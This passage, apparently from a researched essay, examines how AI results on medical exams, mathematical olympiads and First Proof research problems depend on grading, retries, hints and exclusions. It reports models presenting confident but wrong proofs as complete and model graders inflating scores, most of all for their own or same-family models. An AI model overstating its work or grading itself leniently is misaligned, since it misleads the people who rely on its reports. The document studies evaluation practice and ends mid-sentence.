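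Even the strict scores do not prove that ChatGPT would have passed. The real exam converts results to a scale that adjusts for difficulty, so 60% only approximates the passing mark. The Step 3 sample was easier than a real exam and lacked the computer simulation that counts toward the Step 3 score. ChatGPT also answered 76 of the 377 questions (20%) correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

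### Rules set in advance

El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, tested five chatbots in early 2025 on 119 official Step 1 sample questions, using the same instruction for every question. After the first answer to each question, they asked "Are you sure?" twice, whether or not the answer was right, so the answer key could not affect which questions got another try. Grok 2 scored 91.6% on its first answers and never changed one. Copilot rose from 84.9% to 89.9% by the third answer.

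DeepSeek could not process images, and its 23 missing answers counted as wrong. It came last with 86 out of 119, or 72.3%. On the 96 text-only questions it scored 89.6%, level with Copilot. As in the 2023 study, the higher score comes from leaving questions out, but here the reason for each missing answer is clear, and the exclusion depends on the question rather than on a grader's impression of the answer. The lower score measures performance on the whole sample exam, and the higher one measures performance on the questions DeepSeek can read.

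Other recent studies repeat each question to see how far a single run can be trusted. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty Access Examination* (2026), GPT-4o gave the same answer twice on 97.7% of questions. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), the figure for GPT-4o was 70.0%. GPT-4o got at least 90% right on the Spanish exam and did much worse on the Chinese one, and a model that is often uncertain is more likely to change its answers. A model's consistency on one exam is therefore a poor predictor of its consistency on another.

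A scoring rule can also allow for indecision without leaving graders to decide how to treat it. *When AI models take the exam* (2025) compared language models with medical students on course exams. The prompt included a rule that 0.25 or 0.33 points would be deducted for each wrong answer, and an instruction to skip a question if unsure. With four choices and a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average, the same as a blank. The score for a skipped question is therefore fixed before anyone sees the answers, and the question stays in the denominator.

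## Olympiad proofs: who marks them and what help the model had

A mathematical proof is marked on its argument, so someone has to read it and decide whether every step follows, whereas the physicians who graded ChatGPT's multiple-choice answers could compare each one with a key. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students, contestants write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each proof earns 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, and two Chinese companies announced perfect scores a year later. Different people marked these proofs, and the companies disclosed little about how many proofs their systems wrote before submitting one.

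### Right answers without a proof

Some olympiad problems have no final answer to check, because the question states the conclusion to be proved. Problem 2 in 2025 describes a construction with two circles and asks contestants to prove that a certain line is tangent to a third circle. Problem 1 has an answer, but it is easy to guess. It concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The problem asks how many lines can be sunny if n different lines together pass through all the points.

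In the smallest case, n = 3, there are only six points, and sketching shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny, but not 2. The answer is the same for every larger n, so a contestant who solves the smallest case and assumes the pattern continues has the right answer but very little of the proof.

The missing part is a counting argument. The triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its boundary, and a line that isn't a side passes through at most two of them. If n is greater than 3, n such lines can't cover the boundary, since 2n is less than 3(n − 1), so at least one line must be a side. Sides aren't sunny, so removing that line leaves a triangle with n − 1 points per side, n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, and adding sides back shows that 0, 1 and 3 remain possible for every n.

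### How markers award the seven points

Before the exam, the organizers agree on a marking scheme for each problem that lists the points for typical kinds of progress (vEnhance, 2025, *IMO 2024 and 2025*). The schemes are confidential. After the exam, the official markers, called coordinators, settle each mark with input from the leader of the contestant's team. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, they also consult other coordinators to keep the marks consistent.

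Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, wrote a scheme of this kind for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national competition in the same style. Contestants are given positive whole numbers k and d and must prove that for every large enough odd n, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d.

| Step in the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Write digit i as ⌊nᵏ/(2n)ⁱ⌋ mod 2n | 1 |
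| Swap the rounding and the remainder, which makes the expression easy to bound | 3 |
| Show that the digit is at least ⌊n/2ⁱ⌋ | 2 |
| Choose a large enough starting point for n, and prove that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 |

The bound in the third step gets weaker as i grows, so the proof works only if the number of digits is limited. One line is enough to show that it is, because nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ. A solution without that line gets 6 points from a strict marker and perhaps 7 from a lenient one.

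### Human markers, fresh problems

Petrov and colleagues began testing models within hours of the USAMO's release in March 2025, so the models available then could not have seen the problems in training. They tested 11 models in all. Each model wrote four proofs for every problem, and its score is the average of the four marks, not the highest.

Four people marked the 264 proofs. All had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. They first practiced marking on three problems from the previous year. Two of the four then marked each proof independently and wrote down their reasons.

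The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.3, o3 had 9.1 and o4-mini had 8.0. The other seven scored between 0.9 and 2.0. Every proof came with a claim to have solved the problem, except two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. A common fault was to work out a few small cases and assert that the pattern held in general.

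For most of the proofs, the markers did not know which model had written them. But Petrov and colleagues added five models after the initial marking, and those models' proofs were not fully anonymous. The four highest-scoring models are all among these five. Favoritism is unlikely to explain their lead, because the gaps are large. On Problem 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.5 points and o1-pro 0.5, the difference between a nearly complete proof and almost none. Possible prior exposure to the problems is a more serious concern. Three of the four models came out after the problems had become public, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro had certainly not seen them before.

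The scores also can't be compared exactly with those of human contestants. Myers argued in an online exchange (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a proper comparison requires the marking schemes used for human scripts. These aren't public, so Petrov and colleagues had to base theirs on solutions from a mathematics forum. The scores were so low, however, that a somewhat different scheme would hardly have changed the overall result.

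### Model graders on the same proofs

Petrov and colleagues then had three language models mark the same proofs. Each grader received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human markers | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
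| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times the human mark. Its ranking of the models also had almost nothing in common with the human ranking. It ranked QwQ first and the human graders' top model ninth. The inflation was largest for the weakest models, as expected from a lenient grader.

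The marks from o4-mini, itself an OpenAI model, were closer to the human ones, but on average it gave the four OpenAI models 8.5 points too many and the other seven 2.8 too many. Clear writing may explain part of the difference, because the human markers found that OpenAI's models generally presented their proofs better than the rest. Errors may be harder for a model to detect in a well-organized proof.

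Models have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The researchers, who run the MathArena testing project, used a jury of language models for the first round of marking. They also reviewed every solution by hand, because model graders can favor models from their own family and have other biases.

### The gold medals of 2025

Four months after the USAMO test, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35 points at the IMO, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI. Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

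MathArena tested publicly available models, the best of which scored slightly less than 40% (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). The project generated 32 proofs per problem and prompted a model to pick one. With this method, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok 4 21.4% (Huang and Yang, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | MathArena (GPT-5) |
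|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 35 | 35 | 16 |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators | Two independent experts, who did not know the model |
| Proofs per problem | Not stated | Several in parallel, number not stated | 32 |
| Choice of the submitted proof | Not stated | Not stated | By a language model |
| Help | No tools or internet | General tips on IMO problems and a collection of good solutions | Standard instructions |

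OpenAI's choice of its own markers matters less than it would for essays. A complete and correct proof gets 7 points under any sensible scheme, whereas two markers can easily disagree about whether a legal essay deserves a 4 or a 5. OpenAI also published its proofs, as did Google. A commenter on the IMO coordinator's post checked both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to get full marks, despite the odd, rambling style of OpenAI's. But the gold threshold that year was exactly 35, so losing one point for a missing step would have meant silver.

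Google's marks are the better supported of the two, because coordinators applied the same criteria as for students and the IMO's president confirmed the score. But the IMO confirmed only that the submitted answers were complete and correct. Luong and Lockhart note that its review did not cover the system, the process or the model. The public has only each company's word that its model kept to the time limit and had no human help.

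Some claims of official approval deserve less trust than others. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot, though it doesn't name the companies. A quick opinion at a party involves no marking scheme and no discussion with colleagues. The coordinator also pointed out that the IMO publishes a contestant's score even if it is zero, while no formal rules governed AI entries. A company could keep quiet about a poor result, so the announced scores may be a selection of the good ones.

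### Choosing one proof among many

The mathematician Terence Tao responded to the 2025 results with a thought experiment, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces. A national team has six students and a leader, who is often a professional mathematician. The leader might have all six students work on the same problem and submit only the best solution, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, suggest promising approaches, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody succeeds. The students would still write every proof, but Tao thought such changes could let a team that doesn't always reach bronze win gold reliably. He stressed that he wasn't commenting on any particular company.

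A rough calculation supports him. If a student has a 40% chance of solving each problem, the expected score is 16.8 points, ignoring partial credit. If six such students work independently, the chance that at least one solves a given problem is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. If the leader always recognizes a correct proof, the team can expect about 40 points.

GPT-5 had 32 attempts at each problem in MathArena's test but scored only 16 points, so on most problems either none of its proofs was right or the model that chose among them missed the right one. Olympiad problems have no answer key that a program could use to pick the correct proof, so a system needs its own way of telling a correct proof from one that only looks correct. Its score would mean something quite different if a mathematician at the company made the choice instead.

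### "Let us try to solve the problem by induction"

Huang and Yang tried to reach gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model. Their program has the model write several solutions and improve them. The same model then checks each solution step by step, lists errors and gaps, reviews the list, and corrects the solution. This repeats until the solution passes five clean checks or the program rejects it. For Problem 3, they started from 20 samples. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they reported solving five of the six problems.

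For two of the five problems, the researchers added a sentence to the question. After the statement of Problem 1 they wrote, "Let us try to solve the problem by induction," and for Problem 2, "Let us try to solve the problem by analytic geometry."

Huang and Yang disclosed both hints and acknowledged that they helped. They argued that induction and analytic geometry are very general methods, and that the hints mainly saved computing time. In their view, a system with several parallel agents would have assigned one to each method anyway.

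The argument is stronger for Problem 2. Analytic geometry means introducing coordinates and calculating, and models tend to do this unprompted. On the geometry problem in the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues found nine correct proofs among 44, and all nine used algebraic calculation. Gemini would probably have tried this approach without the hint.

Suggesting induction gives away more in Problem 1, where the whole proof consists of reducing each triangle to a smaller one. A contestant given this hint still has to discover that one of the lines must be a side, but no longer has to consider coloring arguments or ways of counting slopes. Without the hint, a system with several agents would also have spent effort on methods that fail and then had to recognize which agent had succeeded. The program's checking step might have been able to identify the successful agent, but in the first version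 of the paper a person chose the method, and the title already claimed that Gemini was capable of winning gold.

Huang and Yang answered the objection with new experiments in later versions. In the third version, they removed the two sentences, changed nothing else, and obtained proofs of both problems using more computation. For the fourth, they also ran the program with Grok 4 and GPT-5, and again got solutions to the first five problems without hints. They changed the title, moved the old hinted proofs to an appendix and added a note on what each version contained. The hints were therefore not necessary, but repeated runs would be needed to find out how often the program succeeds without them.

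Huang and Yang now put the accuracy at about 85.7%, or 36 points. Five perfect solutions are worth 35, so the extra point is presumably partial credit for Problem 6, where the program's proof failed. Their main evidence for the score is the printed proofs, not marks from IMO coordinators.

The best evidence for the method comes from a different competition, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. It took place after the code's release, so Huang and Yang could not have tailored any hints to its problems. MathArena ran the published program on them, and its own experts marked the results. The program scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

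### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), said their models had scored 100% on that year's IMO problems, as AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Huawei's system is called Celia. Xiaohongshu used dots-note-3.0, which was still in beta and was the lightest of three models in its family, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

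InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the story, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), describes the conditions. The technology companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test and that the solutions went to the IMO's organizers for marking. The company described its result as the first perfect score by a language model in the official process.

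It is less clear who marked Huawei's solutions. The organizers did if the company entered on the same terms as Xiaohongshu, but in the remarks that InternetUA reports, only Xiaohongshu mentioned marking by the organizers. All the details about Xiaohongshu's test also come from Xiaohongshu. The coverage doesn't report how many attempts either system made or how it chose its final proofs.

InternetUA adds that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Das reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored a perfect 42. Such scores are plausible, given GPT-5.5's 98% on the USAMO that spring. But InternetUA doesn't report who marked the proofs, and the scores are right only if the marker overlooked no gap in any of the six long arguments.

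### Hundreds of attempts, officially marked

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a lower score from the same olympiad. The system, from the chip company NVIDIA, took part officially. IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold threshold of 29.

The system uses three versions of one language model, without internet access or other tools. In the first round, each version writes 16 proofs for each of eight prompts, for a total of 384 proofs per problem. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving a helpful lemma first or searching for a counterexample. Two of the versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are fully positive. If it accepts none, it selects up to 16 of the best proofs and uses them and the judges' criticisms to write 192 revised proofs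 in the next round. The limit is eight rounds, so the system can write up to 1,728 proofs per problem.

At most three finalists remain, and all three versions of the model mark each one 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. The proof with the highest average goes to the graders. Nobody consults an official solution or mark at any point, so the 30 points are a fair score for a system that writes hundreds of proofs and submits one for each problem. The system found all six submitted proofs within 1,464 GPU-hours, and the whole competition run took about 4,800.

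The graders gave full marks to four of the six proofs and a single point to each of the other two, which were for Problems 3 and 6. The system's own grading, converted to the same scale, came to about 32 points, and a separate panel of models that marked the proofs after the competition gave roughly the same total. This overestimate is much smaller than the one in *Proof or Bluff?*, but all of it comes from the two problems the system failed to solve, where the models gave about twice the official points. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, adding more judges of the same kind would not help.

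Moshkov and colleagues also let the system continue after the deadline. After almost eight and a half hours it produced a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points, which would raise the total to 33. Moshkov and colleagues keep this figure separate from the official result because the system had run past the time limit and the mathematicians had no access to the official marking scheme.

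### Machine-checked proofs

A system can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. This removes most of the grading problem, because the result doesn't depend on a grader's fatigue, the proof's style or which company made the model. Letting the system retry until a proof passes is also harmless, since a wrong proof won't pass by luck. However, the program may accept a correct proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the exam problem.

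Problem 3 from the 2025 IMO shows how easily this can happen. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Contestants must find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for all these functions and all n. The answer is 4. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If a translator overlooks this, the difference becomes 0 whenever the second term is larger, and the condition then holds because every number divides 0. The function f(n) = n² would then qualify, although it fails the real condition: for a = 3 and b = 2, 9 does not divide 8 − 4⁹. Since n² eventually exceeds cn for any constant c, the mistranslated problem has no answer. Lean would accept a proof of that, but the proof would earn no marks at the olympiad.

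Translation can also give away part of the solution. Problem 1 asks which numbers of sunny lines are possible. If the translator writes "prove that the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3", the system no longer has to find the answer. If the translator leaves the answer blank, the system could fill in "the numbers that are possible", which is true by definition and easy to prove, so someone still has to decide whether the blank contains a real answer.

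Who translates the problems therefore matters. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. Experts had first translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems then took two to three days, as Luong and Lockhart acknowledge. In Tao's comparison with a human team, the team leader had rewritten the questions and the students had extra time. Geometry problems can be particularly hard to translate, and Myers noted in 2025 that Lean's mathematical library still lacked some of the definitions needed to state them. If a language model translates the question instead, a person should compare its version with the original, which is much quicker than checking a proof of several pages.

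Formal checking also gives no partial credit, because a proof with even one missing step fails. The official graders gave NVIDIA's system one point each for two incomplete proofs. An all-or-nothing checker would have left it with 28 points, one below the gold threshold.

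## Research problems: solved items and the number attempted

At an olympiad, every system faces the same six problems and loses seven points for each one it fails. Announcements about research mathematics usually list the problems a system solved and often omit those it failed. A list of 40 solved problems could come from a system that tried 50 and solved 80% of them, or from one that tried 4,000 and solved 1%. The solutions are equally valuable either way, but someone with a new problem would much rather use the first system.

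### Ten questions with locked answers

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and invited anyone to try them with AI. Each question came from the work of one of the eleven, who had already solved it with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most are lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The group posted its encrypted answers online and released them on February 13.

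The answers had to be secret because language models are very good at searching the literature, and a model that produces a proof already online may have found it rather than worked it out. Posting the encrypted answers before anyone else began also ensured that they couldn't be changed later. Because every question had an answer, a perfect score was possible, which can't be guaranteed for a set of open problems.

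The secrecy wasn't complete. A sketch of the proof for Question 1 had been on its author's website, and Question 9 is a close variant of a theorem its author published in 2024. The author of Question 10 later found the main idea of the best AI answer in an older paper.

The ten questions are also not a random sample of research mathematics. The group tested about 20 candidates on AI models, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve, and excluded questions for which a model found an existing answer. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the list should not be considered a benchmark, since it is too short and has no formal grading scheme. With so few questions, a system that solves seven of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for its success rate on similar questions.

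### The organizers' own tests

The organizers gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one prompt that allowed web searches and one that discouraged them. They gave the models no further help. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs for every problem, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct. These are two of the three questions with close precedents. The answer to Question 10 was better than the official one because it needed less computation.

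Each author commented on the best of several answers, so two out of ten is not a single-attempt rate. Some of the other answers to Question 9 were wrong.

Question 3 asks for a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states, whose long-run probabilities follow a certain complicated formula. The rules of the process must not use that formula. The models' best answer was the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that can produce a chain with any desired long-run probabilities by building their formula into the rules. The argument was valid but broke the restriction, and a grader who overlooked the restriction could easily have accepted it.

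### Two companies, two procedures

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at all ten problems by an internal model that was still in training. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Aletheia, a mathematics agent based on Gemini that Google DeepMind entered.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered | 10 | 6 |
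| Judged correct after review | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 (8 disputed) |
| System | Successive versions of one model | Aletheia on two base models |
| Human input before the final answer | Suggested strategies for retries; requests to clarify proofs after expert feedback | None |
| Choice between answers | For some problems, the best of a few, by human judgment | The better of two, by human judgment |

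OpenAI's model solved Problems 9 and 10 first. It solved Problem 6 after more training, and Problem 4 two days after that. The five solutions therefore came from several versions of the model, and it isn't clear how many problems a single version would have solved. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was a "fast sprint" and not a properly controlled evaluation.

Google's procedure was much stricter. The team pasted in the questions unchanged and sent every answer through a checking prompt written in advance. But its six solved problems are a best-of-two result. One version of Aletheia solved four problems on its own and the other solved five, and people used their expertise to pick the preferred answer for each problem. Feng and colleagues point out that choosing among attempts in this way offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability.

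Neither version answered Problems 1, 3, 4 or 6, which leaves a mathematician fewer wrong proofs to read. Each version gave six answers; one version got four right and the other got five. OpenAI gave ten answers, of which five were wrong or unconfirmed.

Together, the two companies solved eight of the ten problems. Public efforts solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*: two in the organizers' tests and one more by outside groups that had several models check each other's work. The companies may have had better models, better software around them, or more human help than they disclosed, and the first round's results don't show which of these explains the difference. The total of eight combines the two companies' successes and leaves out their failures, so it isn't the score of any single system. The mathematician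 Daniel Litt told the magazine that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

### Verdicts that changed

OpenAI's chief scientist first said that six of the company's solutions had a high chance of being correct. Within hours, mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one. Six days later, the company revised the number to at least five, after concluding from the official commentary and outside analysis that its proof for Problem 2 was wrong.

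Experts largely agreed about the mathematics in Google's answer to Problem 8 but reached different verdicts. Three outside specialists accepted the proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed doubts, so the team asked for more opinions, and the final count was five in favor and two against. Nobody claimed to have found an error, but the experts disagreed about whether a proof with some vague steps counts as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard that Google had adopted. Google's score is 60% if the proof is accepted and 50% if it is not.

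### The organizers take over the testing

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. Each system had to use publicly available models and solve ten new problems within 24 hours, in one attempt with no further interaction. The organizers published the code, logs and costs. Thirty experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each answer.

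The referees also had a rule for disputes like the one over Problem 8. A gap was minor if a referee was so sure a competent mathematician could fix it that the correction would not need checking. Poor writing or missing citations could not push a correct proof below "minor revisions", the lowest passing grade. This mattered for Problem 2, where three systems adapted a published proof by the problem's author, and one of them copied parts almost line by line without citation. The referees passed all three for their mathematics, although a journal would probably have rejected the copied proof at once.

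A problem could also count as solved without a complete answer. In Problem 3, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is included independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the included ones total at least p with probability at least p. The condition fails for p = 0.6 because, with two weights of 0.5, both have to be included, which happens only 36% of the time. Nobody knows the full answer. The human solution proves that the condition holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system proved it for every p of the form 1/k and for 2/k with k of at least 6, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees accepted this as correct and new, but another panel might have called it partial progress.

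That system was ProofCouncil, a harness (a program that coordinates calls to one or more models). Its answers to six of the ten problems passed. It gave no answer to Problem 6 because errors in OpenAI's service continued past its time limit. Its success rate is 60% if the missing answer counts as a failure and 67% if Problem 6 is excluded. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as "six or seven". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, was also tested alone. It got a separate retry on Problem 6 in that test, and its answer was essentially flawless.

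### A penalty for wrong answers

The third batch, in October 2026, kept the one-shot rule and added negative scores, so that submitting a wrong proof would score worse than submitting nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with a score of 0.5 or more counting as correct. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's score on average only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

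| Problems solved out of 10 | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 |
| Other systems | 5 and 1 | 4, 3 and 0 |
| Average per system | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Solved by at least one system | 7 | 10 |

The last row lists the problems that at least one system solved, so it can only grow as more systems enter. In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but the average system solved fewer than half. Someone choosing a system in advance could not have counted on it to solve all ten.

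Anthropic's entry, Siege, answered five of the ten problems and got three right, a success rate of 30% on all the problems or 60% on those it answered. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, but a user with little time to check proofs might still prefer Siege.

First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. That is correct for OpenAI's model, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine, an increase of three unless Problem 6 counts as solved in June. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own.

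### 372 of about 4,000

On October 6, 2026, between the testing and grading of the third batch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. The 372 problems are about 9.3% of that total.

This figure is useful, and many announcements of AI results in mathematics don't include enough information to calculate one. But it isn't comparable to a score of 9.3% on an exam, because exam writers know that every question can be answered in the time allowed. Among 4,000 open problems, some may be false as stated, some may need theories that nobody has developed, and others may have stayed open only because few people tried them. A success rate of one in ten, which would fail a calculus final, is an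 impressive result on problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

The numerator also combines full and partial solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions make up 5.9% of the 4,000. Proving a conjecture in three dimensions when it is open in every dimension may be a major or a minor advance, but either would add one to the count.

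The choice of the 4,000 problems matters just as much. If OpenAI had left out 2,000 problems on which the model later made no progress, the same 372 results would have given a rate of 18.6%. The rate also varies within the collection. Leech and colleagues count 90 solutions to problems on an AI-compiled list of the top 500 in mathematics, so the model solved at least 18% of those it was given from that list, about twice the overall rate. They also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop from 45% to 9% is more likely to come from a difference between the two sets of problems than from a decline in OpenAI's models.

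Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't yet measure its success rate on problems they choose. The company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. It also disclosed the average computing effort per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress, an estimate that requires knowing how many problems it attempted.

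### Withdrawals and machine-checked proofs

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals lower the 9.3% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but they show that errors can spread when manuscripts build on one another.

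Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in the formal language Lean. The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers had machine-checkable code. The figures may differ because a single result can span several papers.

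### Existence claims and rate claims

One valid proof is enough to show that a model has proved a theorem, however many other problems it failed on, and even if OpenAI picked the problem because it looked easy. Mathematicians can use the theorem either way. If a person supplied the main idea, the theorem is still true, but the model shouldn't get all the credit for proving it.

"This model can solve open problems" may mean only that the model has solved some, which a list of solved problems proves. It may also mean that the model will probably solve the next one. The list is evidence for that only if we also know how many problems were attempted and have some reason to think the next problem resembles the earlier ones. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about AI's mathematical ability, with blanks for details such as the expense, the amount of human supervision,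 the success rate and the level of correctness, none of which a list of theorems provides.

The number of problems attempted also affects how much to trust a proof that nobody has checked thoroughly. Suppose a system correctly solves 200 of 4,000 problems, and its checker accepts all the right proofs and 2% of the 3,800 wrong ones. Of the 276 accepted proofs, 76 (28%) are wrong. The same checker would accept few wrong proofs on an exam that the system mostly gets right. A proof that has passed Lean does not have this problem, however many failures came before it.

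## What the cases share and how much each practice can add

Each of the six cases reached its headline through its own mix of help, retries, exclusions and grading.

| Case and headline | Rewriting or help | Retries | Exclusions | Grader | Disclosed | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, MIT mathematics: 100% | Rewording by hand, sometimes with the method spelled out | Up to 6 automatic attempts, then more by hand | Images, proofs | The authors, with the answer key | Final prompts and programs, no failed prompts | About 71% without retries |
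| GPT-4, MIT curriculum: 100% | Similar solved questions, some identical to the test question | Up to 15 graded answers | Images | GPT-4, with the official solution | Retry procedure and code | About 58% of 96 first answers correct |
| GPT-4, bar exam: 90th percentile | One subquestion at a time | None guided by the key | None reported | Two of the authors (essays) | Written answers and marks | Multiple choice confirmed; 68th percentile in July |
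| ChatGPT, medical exam: near passing | Three question formats | None | Indeterminate answers, in one of two rates | Physicians among the authors | Both rates and the raw answers | 60% to 72% under a strict rule |
| Olympiad proofs: gold or perfect scores | From none to a hint at the method | Up to 1,728 proofs per problem, often not stated | None of the six problems | Official markers, other experts or models | Most proofs, seldom the number of attempts | Hinted problems solved again without hints |
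| Research problems: lists of solved ones | From none to suggested strategies | Several at first, one under later rules | Failures often left off the list | Outside experts, partly Lean | Varies by company and round | One company's count fell from six to five |

A weak procedure didn't always inflate the score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, GPT-4's score hardly changed, and ChatGPT did better on the medical questions in a stricter test than in the original. The two perfect scores at MIT, however, fell by about 30 and 40 points. In both MIT cases, the official answers were used to choose which questions got another attempt, although lenient grading probably explains most of GPT-4's drop there.

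The teams that ran the tests also controlled the marking in the first four cases. At the olympiads and in First Proof, outsiders did much more of the marking.

### Flaws in plain view and flaws out of sight

Some of the problems were in the papers all along. In their methods section, Zhang and colleagues describe passing unsolved questions from one prompting method to the next "until achieving a perfect score". They even write down the quantity they want to maximize for a question:

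max over W of g(f(W, Q), S).

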